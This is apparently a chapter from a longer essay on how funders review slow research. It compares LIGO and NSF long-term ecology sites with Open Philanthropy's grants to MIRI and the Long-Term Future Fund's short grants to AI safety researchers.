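Both programmes had intermediate measures that reviewers could check early and that improved as the final goal came closer. A full set of stream samples brings ecologists closer to a reliable trend, and a detector with less noise can pick up more distant collisions. In both cases, theory links the measure to the goal. For LIGO, a pair of stars whose orbit was shrinking at the predicted rate had already given physicists good evidence for gravitational waves. Without a trusted theory, reviewers could not have treated lower noise as progress towards a detection.

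Of the slow kinds of AI safety research, formal verification seems most likely to have such measures. Suppose a team wants to prove that a program can never send data out of a sealed environment. It could verify the program's memory management in year two and its network code in year four. It could also build a proof library, a collection of computer-checked theorems that later proofs can use. Reviewers could confirm all of these proofs by running the checker themselves.

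Reviewers would still need to ask whether the finished pieces brought the main proof closer to completion. If a proof needs 40 intermediate results and the team has 30, it may look three-quarters finished, but one of the missing ten could be as hard as the original problem. Counting theorems would be worse, since a team can always prove more easy ones. A better measure is how many assumptions the main proof still relies on and how hard independent experts consider each one.

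Verifying one component also gives little evidence about components of a different kind. A proof that a program does not leak its data would be useful by itself, but it would not show that the AI system running inside the program gives honest answers. The team might complete every component on its list and be hardly any closer to showing that.

Ruth's work on betting before a calculation is finished is even harder to review. She could list in advance the cases a good theory should handle, such as bets on the 50th digit of pi, and reviewers could check how many her current definitions cover. This would expose some failures, but it would not show whether a theory that passed every test would help anyone build a safer system.

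Conceptual work on what an agent is may not allow a stable list of test cases, since dropping a case based on a confusion can be progress and still lower the score. Asking experts for a score instead would not solve the problem, because they find papers in agent foundations hard to judge. Reviewers of such work can check for mistakes and say whether the reasoning has become clearer, but they have no measure with a known relation to success, as LIGO's reviewers had with its noise measurements.

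### Programmes that review did not spare

LIGO and the surviving ecology sites are easy to admire because they survived. A project with equally careful reviews but no detection would be cited as an example much less often. Barish came to LIGO from the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas whose builders could measure their progress in kilometres of tunnel. Congress still cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion of spending, when its estimated cost had more than doubled.

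The LTER programme is a fairer test, since its closed sites studied the same core subjects and had the same kind of reviews as the sites that remain. The Baltimore Ecosystem Study had collected data on the city's streams, land and people since 1997. In 2018 the NSF refused it another six-year grant of about $1 million a year, and instead offered three years of funding to publish the remaining results, archive the data and take down the field sites.

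A View from the Beach's *NSF Scotches Long-Term Baltimore Stream Study* (2019), a blog post that reproduces a news report, quotes both sides. Peter Groffman, one of the study's leaders, said the project had been very productive and that he was "a little befuddled". Doug Levey, an NSF programme officer, agreed that the team had done excellent work but blamed "problems with the proposal". Groffman became chair of the network when Collins resigned, so the NSF had now turned down sites led by two successive chairs.

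The two men may both be right, because the NSF judges a site's plans as well as the quality of the record. Its rules require new questions of broad interest and a conceptual framework that explains how the site's measurements will test ecological theories. Jones and Nelson trace the emphasis on these frameworks to the renewal reviews of the 2010s. A site could therefore take every sample for 20 years and still fail its review because its next plan was unconvincing.

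This gives sites a reason to spend money on new ideas instead of continuing old measurements. In its instructions for the Baltimore visit, the NSF acknowledged that the two could conflict because each site had a fixed budget. The blog post's author supported the NSF's approach, arguing that long records are valuable but that other agencies or the city itself could pay for them, leaving the NSF's money for new research.

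Harvard Forest in Massachusetts lost its place more recently. In 2021 Swanson and colleagues chose it as one of three LTER sites with an especially large influence on environmental policy, although two of them worked there. It has the world's longest continuous record of gas exchange between a forest and the air. According to the LTER Network's *Harvard Forest LTER*, the NSF told the site in autumn 2024 that it would not renew its funding. Research continues there as far as other funding allows.

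Neither closure was clearly a wrongful stop. Stopping freed money for the NSF to spend elsewhere, and a new urban site opened in Minneapolis–St. Paul in 2021. But the new site has no equivalent of Baltimore's first 20 years of data, and a missed year of sampling can't be recovered, whereas a mathematician whose grant ends can later resume work from her notes.

Baltimore's scientists had other partners, and the Baltimore Ecosystem Study (2018) announced that they would form a consortium to continue the work. LTER sites can often do this because, according to the NSF's instructions for the visit, they raised about three dollars elsewhere for every dollar of LTER money. The NSF later paid to continue part of the record. Penn State lists a $600,000 grant for long-term studies of Baltimore's streams from September 2021 to August 2026. That is $120,000 a year, about an eighth of what the full site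 had asked for.

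## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of theoretical research at MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers worked mainly on agent foundations. It had no measure comparable to the detector noise that LIGO's reviewers could measure or the samples that visitors to an ecology site could check. It organised a long review, published the critical findings and made a small grant, followed a year later by a much larger one.

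MIRI was founded in 2000. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that it first tried to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. It dropped that assumption around 2003 and later spent several years building a community of people concerned about AI's dangers. In 2013 it switched to full-time technical research, and by 2016 it was spending about $2M a year.

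### Five results and a dozen readers

Open Philanthropy staff had been talking to MIRI for years and still found its work hard to judge, so they asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and arranged reviews of five. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. This also avoided older work that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisors, might have helped to write.

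| Result | Subject | Technical advisors | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection | How a program can reason reliably about programs like itself | 2 | 1 |
| Optimal predictors (a draft) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Inductive coherence | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Asymptotic convergence | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | 1, plus a programme officer | 0 |

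Logical uncertainty is the technical name for Ruth's problem of setting odds on a calculation before finishing it.

The technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, though the reviewer counts for individual papers add up to only seven. The paper on reflection had only one outside reviewer because the funder struggled to find anyone with the right background.

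Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research was supposed to make AI safer. Finally, Dewey, two colleagues and the advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

The advisors were the people best able to assess MIRI's approach, but they had already chosen to work on a different one, which doesn't make their judgement wrong. As MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant, all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed research closer to ordinary machine learning.

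### Nontrivial but unimpressive

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether solving the problems MIRI was studying would make AI safer. Its advisors generally doubted that the solutions would be crucial, though some thought they could help. The advisors agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the research agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

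Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how much progress MIRI had made. Reviewers on both sides found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on reflection was an exception, since its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions on the draft about optimal predictors varied widely. Open Philanthropy thought the five results together looked like the work of an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

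This comparison is harsh, partly because the five results were only a sample. MIRI had released about ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The funder declined to review one that MIRI had written for academic readers, because it didn't meet the other selection criteria. But MIRI itself put forward the reviewed results, so they were presumably not its weakest work.

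MIRI had predicted the reaction, telling Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Nate Soares, then its executive director, estimated an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would call the asymptotic convergence result good on its own, and a 20 per cent chance for inductive coherence. He later explained that the proofs were easy, and that one had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was working out what to prove, which a reviewer can't easily judge from the finished paper.

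If Soares was right, a poor review told the funder little. Bayes' rule shows how little:

odds after the review = odds before × P(review | promising) / P(review | unpromising)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the funder gives the agenda a 20 per cent chance of being promising, and that an expert raves about promising work only 20 per cent of the time and about unpromising work 5 per cent of the time. One unenthusiastic review then lowers the chance from 20 per cent to 17, while one rave raises it to 50. A funder could therefore be right to give little weight to an unenthusiastic review and still act on a rave.

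Ten independent poor reviews, however, would bring the chance down to about 4 per cent. A group that had achieved nothing could also claim that its critics needed more time to understand. One critic of MIRI argued that it could hardly have had a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before, and that weak research was a better explanation than misunderstanding. Soares accepted part of the blame. He said that when Dewey wrote up his understanding midway through the review, it exposed many misunderstandings that Soares should have caught earlier.

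### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5M a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5M a year, and chose the one that best expressed their attitude.

Much of Open Philanthropy's case for giving anything rested on doubt about its own verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the research, and MIRI was less likely than other groups to attract traditional funding, so a grant would make an unusually large difference if the work was better than it looked. Staff also noticed that Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood something the others had missed. But people who find a subject promising also tend to spend longer on it, so experience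 and optimism could go together even if the optimism is mistaken.

The funder gave some of the money for reasons that had little to do with the five results. It valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals, which went back to 2001. It also thought MIRI's senior staff deserved some compensation for the time they had spent on the review.

The grant covered one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, and said it was unlikely to keep funding MIRI two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. MIRI could therefore plan beyond one year, though further funding was not guaranteed. Staff acknowledged that a longer period would suit most of their open questions better.

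A published review can also influence other donors. MIRI's autumn fundraiser that year fell about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, though later gifts closed the gap. Soares wondered beforehand whether people were giving less because they expected Open Philanthropy to pay for everything, or because they took its decision as a signal to give less. Either way, a funder that publishes its doubts may reduce a group's income by more than the amount it withholds.

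### What logical induction achieves

MIRI's result on logical induction is a method of setting the odds in Ruth's problem. MIRI hadn't written it up when Open Philanthropy was recruiting outside reviewers, and asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Dewey heard the result in person and wrote reviews, but no outsider assessed it.

Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors imagine a market in mathematical claims. A share in the claim that a certain digit of pi is 7 pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The price works as a probability, so a price of ten cents means a one in ten chance. Traders buy and sell shares while a separate program slowly proves theorems, which reveals which claims are true.

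A trader can make money from bad odds. If shares in each of the ten possible values of a digit trade at 30 cents, she can sell one of each for $3. The digit has only one value, so she will owe $1 and keep $2.

A subtler mistake is to set prices that add up to $1 but always put 7 at 30 cents. Suppose the market does this for thousands of digits that are too far along to calculate in the time available, and about a tenth of them turn out to be 7s. A trader who keeps selling shares in 7 collects 30 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average, so her profits grow as the program works out the digits.

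Let *W* be the value of a trader's holdings, calculated for every combination of answers that the program hasn't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if

*W* ≥ −*b* at all times, for some fixed *b*, while *W* can grow without limit

In other words, she can win any amount while risking only a fixed sum. Garrabrant and his co-authors call the market a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can do this. They prove that an algorithm can set such prices. In the long run, the market's odds become consistent with one another, and it comes to give high probabilities to many true claims well before the program proves them. Its prices for bets on distant digits of pi settle at about ten cents if no quick method predicts the digits.

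The two papers with the worst reviews each deal with one of the trader's opportunities. Inductive coherence concerns logical relations between claims, for example that a digit cannot be both 3 and 7. Asymptotic convergence concerns learning from how often similar claims have turned out to be true. Soares said that the obvious way to do either made the other impossible, and that seeing this conflict clearly was one of the insights behind logical induction.

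MIRI reported that the reviewers had considered both papers unimportant and this line of research unlikely to be productive. The research had already produced logical induction, but the outside reviewers could not have known that.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so the odds it gives for the 50th digit could be absurd. The result also doesn't show how to make a particular AI system safe. A reader could admire the mathematics and still share the advisors' doubts about its relevance.

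### Dewey's estimate and the 2017 grant

Dewey set out his own view in 2017. He summarised the best case for MIRI's agenda as an argument for basic science. Designers with no satisfactory account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will make mistakes, and even a small mistake in a very powerful system could be catastrophic. Basic research elsewhere, including Turing's, had often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

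But Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve was more promising. He put the chance that mature work on MIRI's agenda would significantly help researchers build safe AI at about 20 per cent if they did little other safety research. He lowered this estimate to about 10 per cent because others were working on alternatives.

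Dewey also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm against the agenda, though he knew that such evidence could mislead. MIRI's work on decision theory had few advocates among philosophers, but he thought highly of it, largely because the few philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously also did. He had no comparable endorsement for the rest of the agenda.

A 10 per cent chance was enough for him to want some of the research to continue, especially since few other funders would pay for it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose and had mixed feelings about paying it to expand.

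In October 2017, Open Philanthropy nevertheless awarded MIRI $3.75M in general support over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant provided $1.25M a year, which was two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant and not far below the $1.5M that Open Philanthropy had rejected.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the funder did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation, both in machine learning and with at least one of the funder's close advisors. Staff had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. They said they would not generally make such a grant based on one review, but that this one had strengthened their existing case for MIRI.

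The balance of the advisors' opinions still left the funder sceptical, but it now thought MIRI's research was much more likely to have "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The funder could believe this and still expect the research to fail.

Open Philanthropy also had a reason for the increase that was unrelated to the mathematics. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. By late 2017 it had made several others and worried less about giving that impression. Some of the increase might therefore have come even without the favourable review.

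### Too early, well judged or lucky

If Open Philanthropy had postponed its review by a few months, rather than a year, outside reviewers could have read the logical induction result, which later changed the funder's mind. MIRI already had the result and published it within weeks of the grant announcement. Outside reviewers hadn't seen it because MIRI had asked for confidentiality.

A later review would probably have been more favourable about MIRI's progress, but it would not necessarily have changed the judgement of the agenda's relevance. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical about the value of the research even after the enthusiastic review.

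The 2016 decision looks better if one compares the two possible errors. By giving $500,000 instead of $1.5M, the funder left MIRI about $1M short for roughly a year, which may have delayed several hires. Committing to two years at the higher rate would have meant spending $3M on work that its advisors thought little of. The smaller grant didn't end the research, as wrongly stopping funding would have, and the funder could still change its mind, which it did.

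However, the funder's money did little to keep that option open. MIRI expected between $1.6M and $2M from other sources in 2016, about enough for its existing staff. But a two-thirds cut would probably end the work of a researcher like Ruth, whose grant pays her whole salary. The 2016 grant also did not pay for the discovery of logical induction, and the extra year mainly gave people time to read the paper.

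The harder criticism is that the decision depended too much on one person's taste. In the invented example, one rave raises the chance that the agenda is promising from 20 per cent to 50. But if ten people had read the paper independently and exactly one had raved, the chance would fall slightly from 20 per cent, to about 18, because the nine who didn't rave are evidence against the agenda. The funder didn't say in its account of the 2017 grant how many people had read the logical induction paper. Christiano and Dewey had already reviewed it in 2016, before the funder settled on the smaller grant.

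Such a review is too noisy to decide when a funder should triple or end its support. It was a better reason for the 2017 increase than it would have been for a first grant to an unknown group, because Open Philanthropy already knew MIRI well. On balance, the small renewable grant was sensible, but the speed of the reversal depended a good deal on luck. If that researcher had been too busy to read the paper, MIRI might have waited another year for the same money.

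A funder could make the outcome depend less on luck by choosing several readers in advance and reporting all their opinions, but it would soon run out of qualified readers in agent foundations. A reader needed to understand the mathematics, know enough machine learning to judge its relevance, take the risks seriously and have no stake in MIRI. Christiano met the first three conditions but had collaborated with MIRI. Most computer science professors had no stake in MIRI but knew less about why it wanted the theorems.

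### Larger grants, less to read

MIRI received two more large grants over the next three years.

| Grant | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5M |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25M |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33M |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85M |

The four grants total about $14.6M. The 2019 grant supplemented the 2017 one, as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains, and the funder later increased it. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 one would provide $4.38M a year for two years, roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets. The 2019 and 2020 grants each arrived while an earlier one was still running, so MIRI avoided a gap like the one Ruth faced when her grant ended.

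Open Philanthropy used a new method to set the size of both later grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted advisors who read and discussed material from several organisations, then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged their proposals, which reduced the effect of any one member's enthusiasm. For example, if five members proposed $1M for an organisation and a sixth proposed $4M, the grant would be $1.5M.

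But averaging doesn't give the members more information. Open Philanthropy admitted that it struggled to understand these organisations well enough to oversee them properly, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. When it announced the 2020 grant, it said its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI was much the same as before. Neither later announcement describes a new review of MIRI's papers like the one in 2016.

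Such a review would have been difficult because MIRI had moved its main effort to research that it mostly kept private, so outside professors could not read much of the research Open Philanthropy was now funding. From 2017, MIRI looked for a new way to build AI systems that people could understand and align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. It also continued its work on agent foundations and published some of it.

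### MIRI stops its own project

In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI gave up on this private research as its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory.

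Speed was part of the reason. Soares argued that AI safety research must be ready before people build AI systems that match or surpass humans, so researchers who are moving too slowly should give up and try something else, even if they might eventually succeed. A year earlier, MIRI had said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. In 2020, some staff still hoped to rescue the project, and MIRI let them try.

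The people closest to the work stopped it after about four years, without an outside review forcing them to. Because MIRI had general support, they did not need to ask the funder or return a project grant. They also knew things that a visiting panel would have struggled to learn. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers had moved to quieter places where they lived and worked in groups. MIRI reported that this had led to shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was leaving the 2017 project. Slow research can evidently benefit from frequent criticism when the critics know the work well and are not deciding whether to renew its funding.

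Relying on researchers to stop their own projects is a weak safeguard because most people are reluctant to declare their own work a failure. MIRI's leaders did declare theirs a failure, but no one can know whether an informed outsider would have spotted the problem in 2018, or whether the project would have recovered by 2022. Both questions are harder to answer because the project was private.

The failure also doesn't settle the argument about the 2016 review, because the papers reviewed belonged to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. In 2020, MIRI highlighted two new mathematical frameworks, one by Garrabrant and one by Vanessa Kosoy, who had written the draft on optimal predictors.

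### Agent foundations leaves MIRI

By the start of 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities, and it now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon wrote that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while recent progress in AI had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would match humans across a wide range of tasks. The median estimate was nine years away, well within the 20-year period in which the 2016 advisors had expected agent foundations to be least useful.

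The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. *MIRI updates*, a newsletter from that month, explains that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it continue as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided that separating made the most sense. The newsletter also praises the team's work.

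This brought MIRI's leaders closer to the advisors' view of the agenda's usefulness, but it doesn't show that the advisors had been right about the mathematics, because Soares and Yudkowsky were worried about time. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI.

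One reader of *MIRI updates* thought MIRI was contradicting itself by campaigning for a halt to AI development, which would give slow research the time it needed, while letting go of the people who did that research. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. A third person, who was helping the team look for a new base, at first thought the decision was a serious mistake, but after talking to the researchers came to think they would be better off at an institution that believed in their work.

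The change disrupted the researchers' work. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's closure, and later on applying for grants and jobs. By contrast, a scientist who loses an HHMI appointment keeps the funding for two years.

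MIRI (2025) described an organisation built around communications and governance teams, with a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky had just published a bestselling book about the danger of superintelligence. MIRI was spending about $7.1M a year, similar to its 2020 budget, and aimed to hold two years of reserves, partly so that it could start long-horizon projects. Such reserves give an organisation some of the security of a long grant, even if its grants are short.

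By MIRI's count, its fundraiser that ended in December 2025 raised $3.4M, including matching money, against a target of $6M. Together with the $10M it had expected to hold at year's end, that would pay for about 20 months of planned spending. MIRI's new projects in 2026 included a news and analysis channel about AI.

Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues have had no team at MIRI since 2024. They left to continue as independent researchers, and it is unclear how many have found steady funding. In August 2024, Demski wrote that he was mostly getting back to his research and taking a break from worrying about money.

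## Year-long grants and short fellowships for AI safety researchers

The researchers who left MIRI in 2024 joined many others who live on one small grant after another. For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main sources of such grants, supporting individuals as well as organisations. It opened in 2017 and had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35M, when it announced its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which runs it. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* points out that other funders often accepted applications only at certain times or expected a long track record.

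### How the fund supported individuals

The grants in the table come from two of the fund's reports, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023).

| Report | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Adam Shimi | Independent alignment research | $60,000 | 1 year |
| 2021 | Anonymous | Extra support during a PhD | $41,869 | 2 years |
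| 2021 | Amon Elders | A PhD with a focus on AI safety | $250,000 | A PhD |
| 2023 | Solomon Sia | Advice on regulating prediction markets | $71,000 | 6 months |
| 2023 | Alexander Turner | Alignment research | $220,000 | 1 year |
| 2023 | Vanessa Kosoy | Half a stipend for alignment theory | $100,000 | 2 years |

Most grants were smaller than these. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) calculated that the fund's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000, compared with $239,000 at Open Philanthropy. Wentworth, an independent researcher whom the fund supported several times, expected to make about $90,000 in 2021. At that rate, $19,000 would last two and a half months. Many small grants topped up another income or paid for something other than a salary, so the typical recipient did not necessarily run out of income that quickly.

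The fund had no separate track for renewals, so researchers who wanted to continue applied again, and a manager considered what their earlier grants had produced. Turner received $30,000 in 2020, the same in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, before the fund approved a full year's stipend. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the stipend application, strongly disagreed with the direction of Turner's research. He supported the application because Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in an approach Habryka thought would probably be fruitless, and he especially wanted to reward work that proved him partly wrong.

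Kosoy, who wrote the draft on optimal predictors that Open Philanthropy's reviewers read in 2016, is a better example of slow research. Habryka, who evaluated Kosoy's work for the fund, had engaged relatively little with its central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them straightforwardly. He relied mainly on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. The fund had already made a grant of similar size in late 2020. Although it was a short-term funder, it kept funding difficult mathematics that its evaluator could not judge directly, because people he trusted thought the work was good.

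A renewal could also fail for reasons unrelated to the research. Late in 2022 the fund raised its standard for grants because less money was available after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28 per cent of the grants made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. A researcher who applied for renewal in 2023 with work as good as before might therefore have lost her income.

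The managers had little time to study each application. Most had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week, according to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023). The fund usually had about five managers and received 90 applications a month in early 2023, which works out at between 45 minutes and two and a half hours per application. Quick rejections would have left more time for the others.

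### The proposal to pay for three months at a time

In early July 2023 the Long Term Future Fund had $992,871 in reserve and was spending about $1M a month. It put on hold the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard. Some applicants didn't know what was happening. One who had applied at the end of April reported in the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) that they had sent two emails over four months without a reply. A manager apologised for missing the emails.

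On 29 August, fund managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh appealed to the public for money in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5M. When a reader asked how urgent the need was, Parikh guessed that $100 given then would be as useful as $140 given three months later, or about $350 given six months later, when the matching would have ended.

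A donor called TylerMaule doubted this. Many of the grants on the fund's waiting list were salaries for six to twelve months, so TylerMaule suggested paying half of each now and holding another round in three months, once larger donors had arrived. Fund staff argued against three-month funding.

One manager replied with a few objections that GPT-4 had drafted, including the risk of favouring quick results, and then added some better ones. The manager said that living on a 12-month grant was already hard, so some researchers would leave for universities or companies, and many of the rest would spend much of their time looking for jobs. A project leader would struggle to hire anyone for three months, and supporting a PhD student for part of a semester might be impossible.

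TylerMaule accepted that researchers would do better with all the money up front, but still preferred to fund 14 people in instalments rather than ten up front. The 14 would achieve more in total as long as instalments reduced each person's output by less than 29 per cent. A researcher who spent one month in three looking for her next job would lose more than that. If she trusted that the second payment would come, she might lose almost nothing, but in August 2023 the fund could not promise that payment.

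Parikh's figures are also somewhat inconsistent. With matching, $100 in August brought the fund $300, and $140 three months later would bring $420, so he was treating early money as 40 per cent more valuable. But his estimate for a six-month delay was $350 without matching, which is only 17 per cent more than $300. At 17 per cent, the donor would be choosing between ten researchers paid up front and fewer than 12 paid in instalments, and instalments would be worse if they reduced each person's output by more than about 14 per cent. Parikh had warned that his numbers were mostly a gut impression, and a colleague also doubted them.

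The idea seems to have gone no further. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1M, or $3.3M with the matching, enough to spend around $550,000 a month for six months. This was a little over half of what it wanted to spend. Donors had used up all of Open Philanthropy's matching offer by 21 December.

Three-month grants would have been especially risky for anyone planning a long project. Two years of work requires one renewal with year-long grants and seven with three-month grants. If the single renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success, each of the seven would need a 98.5 per cent chance to make a researcher equally likely to reach the end of the second year.

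### New funders in 2026

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026) gives several reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Other organisations now make many small grants in AI safety, and the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited the fund's outgoing lead, such as those to individuals, were also legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

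The fund is dividing its remaining $3.7M or so. About $2.8M is for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started. Evaluators there rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The first round was expected to distribute between $15M and $25M, with further rounds about every three months. Frequent rounds let a researcher whose money is running out apply soon, without requiring grants to be short.

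The other $0.9M is a starting grant for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as the LTFF's successor. The fund has full-time staff and accepts applications at any time. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, but the announcement doesn't give a standard grant length or a renewal policy.

EA Funds describes the new fund as tolerant of failure, meaning that it expects most grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for the rest. This differs from failure tolerance in Manso's sense, because a fund can expect most of its grants to fail and still refuse a second grant to anyone whose first one failed.

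The closure also shows that researchers who rely on repeated grants from one funder can lose the reviewers who know their work. The outgoing lead wrote that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which is why the new team did not take over its name. Researchers whose work Habryka has followed for years may be able to apply to him again at Lightcone Commons, but others have to explain several years of slow progress to people who have never heard of them.

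### Ryan Carey's case for longer grants

Ryan Carey, who has worked on AI safety, proposed that funders support people with good records for two to five years at a time. He said about 12 months was the norm even for very capable people. With longer grants, researchers would write fewer applications and funders would read fewer. Researchers could also plan further ahead, but Carey thought the greatest benefit would be career security. People value security more as they get older, particularly if they want children, and he suspected that funders overlook this because most of them have permanent jobs.

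Longer grants may save little paperwork. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) reports that each of his grant applications took about a day to write and that he usually had an answer in a month. One day a year is less than half a per cent of a researcher's working time. Since annual applications can be this short, a funder that wants to save researchers' time might do better to shorten its forms than to lengthen its grants.

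Wentworth's applications were quick partly because he had already done most of the work in public. He advised newcomers to first post their research strategy online, with their reasons for believing in it and plenty of examples, and guessed that someone with his background would need a few months to prepare. He considered this writing part of the job in a field that had not yet agreed on its basic concepts. But applying this way favours people who can explain half-formed ideas to strangers. He was also writing when the LTFF complained of having too few good projects to fund. Less than two years later, he relayed reports that it could not afford all the grants it wanted to make.

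A quick application does not make a researcher's career more secure, however. An applicant may finish the form in a day and still spend the next month wondering whether to look for another job. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants increased interest in risky projects only among tenured professors, which suggests that people need some security before they will use extra time to take risks. Carey also argued that providing security could cost less than improving salaries and offices, since some people have never had an application refused and would probably return money they did not need.

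Whether it is cheap depends on how often the funder would have stopped paying. If a researcher has a chance *r* of winning each annual renewal, the expected number of years of funding out of five is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + *r*⁴

A researcher with a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time would receive about 4.5 years of funding on average, so a five-year promise costs the funder about 10 per cent more. If the chance is 60 per cent, the average falls to 2.3 years and the promise more than doubles the cost. This supports Carey's proposal for researchers with a strong record, but with newcomers the funder would give up a valuable option to stop funding.

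One reply to Carey was that most funders do not have several years' money in reserve. Donors to funds such as the LTFF expect their money to be spent within about a year and complain if it is held for longer. Suppose a fund receives $12M a year and pays each researcher $80,000 a year. With one-year grants, it can support 150 people immediately. If it pays for five years upfront, it can support only 30 in the first year and does not reach 150 until the fifth. A funder who expects advanced AI within five years will not want to wait. It could promise the later years without setting the money aside, but researchers would have to trust a fund with one month's reserves to raise the rest.

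Another objection is that independent research does not suit some people. Adam Gleave, who evaluated Shimi's application, wrote in the fund's 2021 report that he set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research because few people are productive in isolation. He recommended a one-year grant for Shimi, who already had a PhD, spoke to an experienced alignment researcher for about an hour a week and hoped to join an organisation later. A longer grant might have made it easier for Shimi to put off finding colleagues.

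A critic of the fund thought this caution was inconsistent, since a PhD can also make people miserable and takes several times as long as most grants. Gleave's own report included $250,000 for a PhD. The critic suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return the unspent money. A fund manager thought the LTFF had done this a few times but wasn't sure. This lets a researcher leave a bad project without waiting for a review, but it doesn't help the funder if the researcher is the only person who still believes in the project.

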